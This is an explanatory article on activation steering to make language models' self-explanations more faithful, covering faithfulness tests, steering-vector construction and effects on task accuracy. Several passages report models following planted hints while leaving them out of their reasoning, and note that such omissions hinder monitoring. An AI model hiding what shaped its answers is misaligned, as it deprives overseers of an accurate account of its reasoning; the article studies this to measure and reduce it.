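# Steering a language model's activations to make its explanations more faithful, and what this does to task accuracy

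## Self-explanations, faithfulness and activation steering

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. When asked why it gave an answer, it usually produces a fluent explanation, but these explanations often omit or misstate what produced the answer. Between 2024 and 2026, a handful of research groups tried to address this known problem with activation steering, a technique for changing the text a model writes. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state without changing its trained weights. The groups worked with open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

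More faithful explanations are less useful if the model also gets more questions wrong, so task accuracy is the obvious thing to check. Whether steering can change accuracy depends largely on whether the model explains itself before or after it answers.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A self-explanation is text in which a model states why it gave, or is about to give, an answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that in earlier interpretability work, a separate model or algorithm usually generated the explanation. Now the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, though nothing guarantees that it does.

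Two standards apply to such a text, and people confuse them easily. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that most later work adopts. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". (The word "faithful" also describes a summary or answer that sticks to a supplied document, a separate sense that plays no part in what follows.)

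A model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One pathway roughly estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the explanation differs from the computation because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The company also cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, so its account of the addition may be incomplete.

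The sum in that example is right, and carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, but the explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't describe what this model did. An explanation can also be faithful but factually wrong. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that need an intermediate fact, such as the name of a film's director when the question asks for the director's country. On one question, the model correctly answered "Japan" but cited the wrong link, the games company Square Enix. The researchers found the same wrong link when they decoded the model's activations, so they counted the explanation as faithful. For anyone trying to debug the model, a faithful report of a mistake is more useful than a textbook justification that the model never used.

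Jacovi and Goldberg worried about people who act on explanations. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with the model's stated reasons, and takes those reasons for the real ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because its persuasiveness stops the judge from looking further. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, provides some evidence for this concern, reporting cases in which explanations hid the influence of social bias on an answer and others in which they misled about which medical evidence had affected the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the demand for user-friendly explanations may be pushing developers towards plausibility at the expense of faithfulness, though this is a conjecture about incentives more than a measurement.

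These definitions imply that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which differ in what they count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read must lose some of what happened inside the model. The claim that steering "makes explanations faithful" is therefore shorthand, since an experiment can show only that more explanations pass a given test or that they score higher on it.

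### What steering changes inside the model

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In models of this size, the list then passes through a few dozen layers, each of which modifies it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation and typically contains a few thousand numbers.

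Each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from the current token and earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms what has arrived. Neither step overwrites the activation. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers read from and add to in turn. For token k and layer ℓ, Bhan and colleagues give the rule, in slightly different notation, as:

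h(k, ℓ) = h(k, ℓ−1) + a(k, ℓ) + m(k, ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and m is the output of the feed-forward network. The attention term a(k, ℓ) depends only on the previous layer's activations at tokens 1 to k. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

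Steering adds one more term to the sum. At a chosen layer and token, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a single number. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and v were (0, 0.6, 0.8). With α = 5 the steered activation would be (2, 2, 4.5). The model then carries on as usual from the altered numbers.

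The vector v is usually a difference of means, the average activation over one set of examples (say, faithful explanations) minus the average over a contrasting set. Researchers have not settled why such a simple operation shifts something as complex as the content of an explanation. The usual explanation is that models represent many properties as directions in activation space, so moving activations along a direction strengthens the corresponding property. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a version of this idea but describes the precise reason steering works as unclear.

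The first of three settings an experimenter must choose is the layer to steer. For a given text, steering leaves everything below that layer unchanged, so *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) searches for the mechanism only from that layer up. Steering a low layer gives the model many layers in which to use the change, but also many in which the change can disrupt something else. Bhan and colleagues steer every layer at which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, detects faithfulness well enough. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) also use a probe, but to help pick a single layer.

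An experimenter can add v only at the last token of the prompt, which affects later tokens only indirectly, through attention, or add it at every token the model generates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how confident models claim to be, compared steering at the last prompt token, at every answer token, and at both. Steering at the answer tokens gave the most stable results. This offers some guidance for work on explanations, though the paper studied a different behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues add their vector at every generated token.

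The strength α and the length of v together set how far the activation moves, so strengths can't be compared across papers by α alone. Nguyen and colleagues scale v to length 1 and use α of 2.5, 5 or 7.5, so α = 5 moves the activation by a distance of 5. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, v is as long as the average activation at its layer, so even α = 1 moves the activation by about its own length. A negative α moves the activation away from the property, which is how Bhan and colleagues steer against a "hallucination" vector.

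Steering has no visible effect if it is too weak and ruins the text if it is too strong. *Fusion Steering* (2025) includes an example of this damage on a factual question whose correct answer was 7. The unsteered model replied fluently with "Episode 4", but under one form of steering it wrote "7" again and again. A scorer that only searched the output for the correct number would count this as an improvement, which is a reason to measure text quality separately from accuracy.

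### Steering after the answer and steering before it

Suppose a model has to label this invented news story "business" or "world": "Shares in Chilean copper miners fell on Tuesday after the government in Santiago announced a new export tax." The correct label is "business". Both labels come from AG News, a standard collection of news articles for testing classifiers. Bhan and colleagues found that unfaithful explanations for one of these labels often invoked concepts that belong to the other.

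Suppose that the model leans on a shortcut: foreign place names push it towards "world".

In the first arrangement, predict-then-explain, the model answers before it is asked for a reason. It reads the story and the question, the activation at the last prompt token gives "world" a probability of, say, 0.6, and the model writes "world". The user then asks for an explanation. (Bhan and colleagues use the words "Give me a simple explanation of your answer.") Without steering, the model writes that the story concerns a government's decision on trade, which is plausible but leaves out the place names. Suppose the experimenter switches steering on at the first token of the explanation and it works as intended. The model then writes that the story mentions Chile and Santiago and so looks like foreign news. This explanation is more faithful, but the label is still "world", which is wrong.

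It could not have been otherwise. Attention only looks backwards, so a vector added at the explanation's tokens cannot reach the activations that produced the label, and the label is already on the page in any case. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and e for the explanation, with a subscript α on whatever steering affects:

P(y, e | x) = P(y | x) · P_α(e | x, y)

The strength α does not appear in the first factor, so accuracy stays the same at any strength, even one that turns the explanation into gibberish. Unchanged accuracy in this arrangement therefore cannot show whether the vector is harmless.

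The guarantee holds only if steering is off while the model reads the prompt and writes the label, so researchers need to report which tokens they steered, which Bhan and colleagues do not. It covers only the label as first written. A steered explanation might still support "business" when the label is "world", which would leave a reader unsure which to believe. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the next question in a conversation, because the model will answer that question with the steered explanation in its context.

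In the second arrangement, the model is prompted to reason first, in a chain of thought, and give the label at the end. Without steering, it might write that a government has changed its trade policy, that this is international news, and that the label is "world". With steering on from the first token of the reasoning, it might write that Chile and Santiago suggest foreign news but that the story is about share prices and a tax on companies, and then give the label "business". In this example, putting the shortcut into words leads the model to a better answer. Steering could just as easily make an answer worse. If it made the model dwell on every place name, a story that the model would have correctly labelled "business" could end up labelled "world".

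With r for the reasoning, the probability of an answer is now

P_α(y | x) = Σ_r P_α(r | x) · P_α(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. Steering enters twice. It changes which reasoning the model writes, and the answer follows from different text. It can also change the answer when the text comes out word for word the same, since the attention heads at the answer read activations that still carry the added vector. Switching steering off just before the label would remove the push at the label itself and leave both of these effects in place. Nothing in the algebra says whether accuracy will rise or fall, so someone has to measure it.

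Faithfulness is also harder to interpret when the model reasons before it answers. If the explanation comes after the answer, a more faithful one can only be a better description of a finished process. If the reasoning comes first, steering may change the process itself as well as the text. This problem affects the test used by Nguyen and colleagues, who plant a misleading hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They acknowledge that this does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. If steering increases the number of mentions, the model may be disclosing an influence that was already there. Alternatively, the vector may have drawn the model's attention to the hint and made it follow the hint more often, in which case the reasoning would look more open while the answers got worse.

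## How an explanation is scored as faithful or unfaithful

To build a steering vector, researchers need explanations already labelled faithful or unfaithful, and the vector will push the model towards whatever the labelling method counts as faithful. If explanations count as faithful when they mention a hint, steering may make the model mention hints without making the rest of what it writes more faithful. Steering experiments have used three scores to label explanations, and these scores measure quite different things.

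### Planting a cue

The simplest score is cue acknowledgement, which Nguyen and colleagues use to test whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint, or cue, planted in the prompt. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a cue and chooses, say, B. The experimenter then picks another option at random, say D, adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" before the question, and has the model reason and answer again. The test only counts questions where the model switches to D. The added sentence must have caused the switch, because the model always picks its most probable next token and nothing else in the prompt has changed. The chain of thought scores 1 if it mentions the professor and 0 if it doesn't.

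A second language model judges whether the explanation mentions the cue. Zaman and Srivastava avoid a keyword search because a model may mention the professor only at the end, to compare answers, without the cue having shaped its reasoning. Their judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time.

They tested three kinds of cue on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Besides the professor cue, one cue hid the answer in a block of metadata, and another marked it with black squares after some worked examples had marked the correct options the same way. In every combination of model, cue and question set, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to the cued answer did not mention the cue. With the metadata and the black squares, nearly all of them left it out. Below, "hidden cue use" means the fraction of cue-following answers whose reasoning leaves out the cue.

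Hidden cue use is measured as a share of the answers that follow the cue, and steering can change how many do. Suppose that without steering, 40 answers out of 100 follow the cue and 32 of those explanations leave it out, a rate of 80%. With steering, 20 follow it and 14 leave it out, a rate of 70%. The explanations now look more faithful, but the number that mention the cue has fallen from 8 to 6, and the main change is that the model follows the cue less often. Anyone comparing a steered model with an unsteered one therefore needs the counts as well as the rate.

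The test also stops working on models that ignore the cues, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably, and that the company retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is less of a worry for the small open-weight models that researchers steer, which still follow the cues.

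### Cutting the reasoning short

Early answering needs no cue, so it works on any chain of thought. It comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). If a model relies on its written reasoning, cutting the reasoning short should change the answer.

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this test with the question "5! equals what?" In its chain of thought, the model writes 5! as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, multiplies to get 120, and states the answer. The experimenter gives the model the question and only the first step, makes it answer, then repeats this with two steps, and so on. If the model can't produce 120 until it has seen the later steps, its answer probably depends at least partly on the reasoning.

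The score is the area over a curve. Let q(t) be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after reading a fraction t of the reasoning. Then

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ q(t) dt

In a made-up example, q is 0.2 with no steps and rises to 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0 as the three steps are added. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area over the curve of about 0.37. A model that was nearly certain from the start, with q values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.0, would score about 0.02.

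Lanham and colleagues used the percentage of answers in a whole dataset that already match the final one, which scores a task rather than a single explanation. Ley and colleagues needed a label for each chain of thought, so they used probabilities instead, which give each one its own score. They then split the scores at the median, so half of the explanations count as faithful even if the whole batch scores badly.

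The scores depend heavily on the task. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. They also found little relation between the area over the curve and how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning before answering barely improved accuracy, yet the area over the curve was the second highest of all the tasks, so a model can depend on its reasoning without getting more answers right.

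*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) interprets a low area as a sign that most of the reasoning is after-the-fact rationalisation. That seems too hasty, since a model that has memorised 5! and then correctly explains what a factorial is will also score near zero. The opposite error is also possible, because a model given the professor's hint might argue for D at length and come to depend on that argument, scoring well without ever mentioning the professor. Early answering does not check what the steps claim. The paper also reports hint use, which partly covers this gap.

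Even two measures that follow a chain of thought step by step can be almost uncorrelated. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared two such measures across 56 combinations of model and benchmark and found a rank correlation of 0.048. The first, an internal version of early answering, is the share of cases in which the model has settled on its answer by the midpoint. The second measures whether the text reaches the answer at the same time as the model does internally.

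### Decoding the missing link in two-step questions

Cue acknowledgement and early answering treat the model as a box with inputs and outputs. NeuroFaith, in the January 2026 version by Bhan and colleagues, looks at the activations that produced the answer. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the explanation and extracts the concepts that it gives as reasons. The researchers test each concept c inside the model that wrote the explanation and obtain a number I(c). The faithfulness of explanation e for input x is the share of its p concepts with a positive number:

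F(x, e) = (1/p) · Σᵢ 1[I(cᵢ) > 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An explanation that names four concepts, three of which pass, scores 0.75.

How to compute I(c) depends on the task. For example, a two-step question might ask which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and the link between film and country is Ingmar Bergman. An explanation names only one link, so F is either 0 or 1.

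Bhan and colleagues look for the link using Patchscopes, a method that makes a model put its own activations into words. They take the activation at the last token of "Persona" from each of seven fairly early layers and paste it into a fresh prompt, "What is the following?", in place of a dummy word. The model then describes what it has been given. They do this at two depths, which gives fourteen short descriptions per question. The explanation counts as faithful if its link appears in any of them.

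One question was who the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse is. The model correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. The decoded descriptions mentioned Noam Chomsky but not Halle, so the explanation counted as unfaithful.

Finding a name in the activations shows that the model had represented it, but not that the answer depended on it. Failing to find one is also ambiguous. Even when the models answered correctly, the decoder found the correct link only 48 to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often take shortcuts, going from the film straight to the country, but a decoder that misses links would produce the same figure. For 15 to 20% of correct answers, depending on the model, the explanation named the right link and the decoder didn't find it. The paper labels these cases "explainer parrot", though some may well be true explanations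 that the decoder failed to confirm.

Bhan and colleagues tested whether the score tracks anything useful. They took questions a model had answered wrongly and told it the correct link. This hint should help a lot if the model's explanation had named the wrong link. If the explanation had named the right one, the mistake presumably came in the second step, so the hint should help less. If the faithfulness score is good, this contrast should be larger among the explanations it rates as faithful. They ran the same check with a hint for the second step, and a third in which they changed the second half of questions the model had answered correctly. On 352 questions, NeuroFaith did better than two older kinds of score in 6 of 9 comparisons, and on the full dataset the contrast was in the expected direction in 8 of 9. Several of the differences are close to zero and the paper gives no error bars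 for them, so this is mild support for the score.

### Erasing concepts in text classification

For classification, Bhan and colleagues measure whether removing a concept changes the answer, because there is no single link to look for. They used AG News, where the model labels news as world, sport, business, or science and technology, and Ledgar, where it sorts contract clauses into amendments, survival, terminations and terms. Each dataset comes with a fixed list of concepts, such as "financial markets" for news or "notice periods" for contracts.

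For each concept they compute a difference of means between texts that contain it and texts that don't, and then subtract it while the model reads the text:

h ← h − λc

Here c stands for the concept's vector, and the erasure intensity λ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step they record the probability of the label that the model originally chose, and fit a straight line through the eleven points:

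probability = β₀ + β₁λ

The concept's score I(c) is the slope β₁ if the slope passes a significance test at the 1% level, and zero otherwise.

Read literally, the formula for F has a sign problem, because it fails every concept that supported the model's answer and passes those that worked against it. Suppose the model labels a story "business" with probability 0.9, and fully erasing "financial markets" lowers that to 0.5. The slope is about −0.4. F counts only concepts with a score above zero, so "financial markets" fails even though it supported the label.

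The researchers probably reversed the sign somewhere without saying so in the paper. On AG News, Gemma-2 9B has an average F of 96% on the stories it labels correctly. Taken literally, this would mean that erasing almost any concept it cites makes it more confident, which is hard to believe of a model that gets 89% of the labels right. The paper also describes a gradient-based score, for which a positive number does mean support, so the condition may have been written for that score. Someone who implemented the formula as printed would get the faithful and unfaithful labels backwards. Two-step questions have no slope, so the problem doesn't affect their scores or the steering results, which use only those questions.

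A less obvious weakness of the significance test is that it can pass concepts that have very little effect. The eleven probabilities are calculated exactly, without sampling noise, so they deviate from the fitted line only if the relationship is curved. A concept whose erasure lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, in a nearly straight line, would pass as easily as one whose erasure halves it.

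The table shows Bhan and colleagues' results without steering. Each faithfulness entry gives the average F for answers the model got right, followed by the average for answers it got wrong.

| Model | Two-step accuracy | Two-step faithfulness (right / wrong) | AG News accuracy | AG News faithfulness (right / wrong) | Ledgar accuracy | Ledgar faithfulness (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
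| Gemma-2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% / 57.6% | 86.5% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 40.3% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% / 55.0% | 88.7% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 59.7% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% / 60.2% | 88.9% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 58.1% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% / 32.6% | 80.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 82.9% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

Explanations of correct answers score higher in 9 of the 12 comparisons, which fits the paper's suggestion that right answers tend to rest on relevant concepts. There is less evidence for the suggestion that more accurate models are also more faithful. Mistral is the most accurate model on Ledgar and has the most faithful explanations there, but on AG News it is the least accurate and has the second most faithful explanations. The three Gemma models are within 2.4 points of one another in accuracy on AG News, while their faithfulness on correct answers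 ranges from 55% to 96%. At least in unsteered models, then, accuracy is a poor predictor of how faithful the explanations will be.

### False claims, omissions and silence about a hint

The model labelled the copper story "world" because of its foreign place names, but explained that the story was about a government's decision on trade. If NeuroFaith extracts "global politics" from this explanation, and erasing that concept lowers the probability of "world", the explanation scores a perfect 1 even though it omits the place names. F penalizes false reasons but not the omission of true ones, because it is calculated only from the concepts an explanation mentions. If an explanation has three sound concepts and one doubtful one, dropping the doubtful one could raise its score from 0.75 to 1. A vector built from such labels might partly encode caution or brevity, which wouldn't be apparent from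 the score alone.

In classification, Qwen3-32B checks the explanation only for concepts that the original text contains, so it can miss a reason that the model made up entirely. In two-step questions, one kind of omission does count against the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answers "Germany", but its explanation scores 0 because it names no link at all.

Cue acknowledgement has nearly the opposite weakness. It checks only for one omission that the experimenter set up in advance, so a chain of thought that credits the professor and then makes up some chemistry passes. Both gaps matter to someone who reads explanations to monitor a model. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of earlier work, notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves key factors out of its reasoning.

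Zaman and Srivastava use three kinds of evidence to argue that an explanation shouldn't count as unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. Any readable explanation has to leave something out, as Jacovi and Goldberg also argued, so one that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false.

They first took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and scored them with other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one. In another, they retrained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. But like early answering, these tests show only that the reasoning affects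 the answer, not that it describes what produced the answer.

The second piece of evidence is a measure they call faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. They drew 128 samples per question. If n of these switch to the hinted answer and c of those n mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, extra samples made hardly any difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the silence about the professor reflects incompleteness, since a model that was truly unfaithful would stay silent however often one asked.

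This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint in 13% of its explanations has about a 0.89 chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen tries. People normally read only one explanation, and about seven times out of eight it would not mention the professor. The contrast between hints doesn't settle the question either, since the curve will rise for any hint the model mentions occasionally and stay flat for one it never mentions. The abstract also attributes the omissions to tight token limits, but the experiment drew more explanations without asking for longer ones.

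Their third test traces how the hint reaches the answer. Let x be the plain question and x_h the question with the hint, with c and c_h the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. They compute

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For the indirect effect, the model gets the question without a hint, along with reasoning it wrote under a hint's influence. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and question set, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which reveals the answer, and the indirect effect was larger for black squares.

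This shows that such reasoning affects the answer, because part of the hint's influence passes through the text. But a reader still can't tell from the text that there was a hint. The result would be the same if the model wrote a persuasive argument for the professor's answer because the professor gave it. Mayne and colleagues distinguish between explanations that help cause an answer and explanations that describe how the model reached it.

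Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They describe the cue test as a measure of reporting, and it works well for that purpose. The model switched its answer because of the professor and didn't say so, which is worth correcting whether or not it is called unfaithful.

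### Predicting the model's behaviour

Another way to catch omissions is to ask whether an explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne and colleagues show a predictor, itself a language model, a question and the answer that the model under test gave. The predictor must guess how that model will answer a similar question, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. Their score, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

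NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The similar questions come from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income, and most differ from the original in at most two features, like a patient's age. Using real data avoids artificial edits, which can produce medically impossible patients.

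Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped the predictors less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that the gain does not come merely from having a sensible text to read. Roughly 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The test thus revealed an unstated influence without a planted cue. Because NSG is an average over a dataset, it does not by itself provide the labelled examples that a steering vector needs.

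Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, also use the model's internal activations, but they compare causes where NeuroFaith compares concepts. They change a few words of a question so that the correct answer changes, and run the model on both versions. Then they use activation patching, which means copying a single activation from the original run into the altered one and measuring how far the original output recovers. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of how much each part of the computation mattered. They make one grid for the answer and one for the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. On 100 questions from CoS-E, a commonsense dataset, the chat version of Gemma-2 9B scored 0.39 and the version without chat training scored 0.18.

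A high score means that the same activations produced the answer and the explanation. It doesn't measure whether the explanation is true, which is why Bhan and colleagues criticize scores of this type.

Yeo and colleagues also ran two older tests on the same models. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. The other test inserts a stray word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. On CoS-E, the 9B and 27B chat models scored similarly on Causal Faithfulness (0.39 and 0.37) and on the stray-word test (57% and 59%). Their CC-SHAP scores were 0.89 and 0.15, so a researcher who used only that test would have concluded that the larger model's explanations were far less faithful.

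## How a faithfulness vector is derived

Once a model's explanations have been sorted into faithful and unfaithful groups by score, the simplest way to get a steering vector is to take the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The vector depends on which tokens are averaged and on what else differs between the groups. Researchers have also derived vectors by optimisation and from texts they wrote themselves, classifier weights, and work on hallucination and deception.

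### Subtracting one average from another

Bhan and colleagues join each question, the model's answer and its explanation into one text, run the model on it, and record the activation at the last token in every layer. They keep only explanations with a faithfulness score F of exactly 0 or 1, so an explanation with three sound concepts out of four is excluded. They then compute one vector per layer by subtracting the average activation for unfaithful explanations from the average for faithful ones.

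Nguyen and colleagues start from multiple-choice questions in GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (reasoning puzzles). Each prompt contains one of four misleading cues: a professor's opinion, a block of metadata, grading code that gives the answer away, or a notice that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. Another model, GPT-5 nano, judges whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtract the average for responses that don't mention the cue from the average for those that do. They call this the contrastive method, and it gives one vector at one layer.

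A chain of thought that mentions the professor only to disagree with him counts as faithful here, because the judge's label doesn't depend on whether the model followed the cue. Averaging activations over the whole response also includes those at the words about the professor, so the vector may partly represent the topic of professors. Bhan and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the last token's activations, but their vector then describes an explanation the model has already finished.

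The groups can be small and uneven. On GPQA with the professor cue, Gemma-3 12B gave Nguyen and colleagues 171 responses that mention the cue and 112 that don't. With the metadata cue, Qwen-3.5 9B gave them 41 and 242. Sampling error adds a random component to the vector, with an expected squared length of

V · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and V is the variance of the activations, summed over all their entries. For the same V, the 41 and 242 responses give almost twice as much squared error as the 171 and 112.

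Random error also makes a vector longer, so a large difference between two small groups of examples may be mostly noise. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, saw something like this when they built vectors for 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to sycophancy, in Llama 3.1 8B. As they added examples, the raw difference between the groups shrank and steering improved. They advise collecting more examples instead of looking for more extreme ones.

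### A worked example in two dimensions

Take activations with only two entries. Two faithful explanations have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), and two unfaithful ones have (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The faithful average is (2, 2) and the unfaithful average is (0, 1), so

v = (2, 2) − (0, 1) = (2, 1)

The length of v is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24. Dividing v by its length gives the normalised vector (0.89, 0.45), and multiplying that by α = 5 gives (4.47, 2.24).

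Bhan and colleagues add their vectors without normalising them, at a strength of 1, which would move an activation at the unfaithful average, (0, 1), to the faithful average, (2, 2). Nguyen and colleagues normalise first and use α = 5, which would move the same activation to (4.47, 3.24), more than twice as far and well beyond either faithful example. Normalising discards the distance between the groups, so a fixed α can be a modest push at one layer and a very large one at another. Bhan and colleagues' method has a different risk because it steers several layers at once. Each layer adds to the running sum, so the combined push can exceed the distance between the averages at any single layer.

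The same vector can serve as a classifier. Each example's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its activation and v. The faithful examples score 7 and 5, and the unfaithful ones score 3 and −1. The midpoint between the two groups' averages scores 3.5, so classifying every example above 3.5 as faithful gets all four right. Bhan and colleagues' linear probes work this way.

### When the vector picks up the class label

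In text classification, faithful explanations may be more common for some labels than for others. Then v also contains the difference between the labels.

Say that 80% of the faithful examples and 20% of the unfaithful ones belong to class A, and the rest to class B. On some third axis that has nothing to do with faithfulness, class A averages +1 and class B averages −1, a difference of 2. The faithful average on this axis is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the unfaithful average is −0.6. So v gains 1.2 on an axis that only distinguishes the classes. In general, the contamination is

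(share of A among faithful − share of A among unfaithful) × (mean of A − mean of B)

With this extra axis, the vector from the previous example becomes (2, 1, 1.2). Normalising it and multiplying by 5 gives a push of about 2.4 along the class axis, which is more than the distance between the classes. This push could change the answer if the model had not yet chosen a label. If it had already answered, the explanation might shift towards reasons that favour class A.

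Averaging within classes keeps class differences from contaminating the vector. For each class, this method subtracts the average of the unfaithful examples from the average of the faithful ones, then averages the resulting vectors across classes. Both averages in each subtraction contain the same class mean, so it cancels. Bhan and colleagues use class-averaged vectors for this purpose in their classification tasks.

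The method needs enough examples of both kinds in every class. On AG News, Gemma-2 9B's explanations score so high that at most about 180 of the 4,000 in the dataset could have an F of 0. That is an average of around 45 for each of the four classes, and probably fewer.

Averaging over one confounder also removes only that confounder. The two-step questions have no class labels, but faithfulness on them is related to whether the answer is correct. Bhan and colleagues sampled 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers per model. Their faithfulness rates imply that about 53% of the faithful explanations from the largest model, Gemma-2 27B, accompany correct answers, compared with 44% of the unfaithful ones. For the smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, the figures are 46% and 55%. A plain difference of means would therefore point slightly towards features associated with correct answers in the 27B model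 and with incorrect answers in the 2B model.

Nguyen and colleagues' contrastive vectors also mix following a cue with mentioning it. Their rates for Gemma-3 12B on GPQA imply that roughly 79% of the responses that mention the cue choose the cued answer, against 64% of those that don't. So the vector meant to represent mentioning the cue also includes about a seventh of the average difference in activations between following the cue and not following it.

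### Templates and optimised vectors

In their synthetic method, Nguyen and colleagues write two kinds of template response, one that mentions the cue and one that ignores it, and attach them to the training prompts. An invented pair might be "The prompt says a professor favours C, which I am taking into account" and "I will compare the options one by one." The model processes these texts without generating any of its own, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds. Each GPQA setting uses roughly 260 to 290 texts of each kind.

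Using templates requires no judge and keeps the groups equal in size. If both kinds of template follow the same questions, the content of the questions largely cancels out. But the vector also includes every difference in wording between the templates, and a model's representation of a sentence may depend on whether it read the sentence or generated it. Even so, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* that vectors from such outside texts were about as useful as vectors from the model's own output.

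Two of Nguyen and colleagues' methods don't compare groups at all. They choose a passage that they would like the model to write and search for the vector that makes it most likely. For a prompt x and a target passage of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the search minimises

L(v) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, v)

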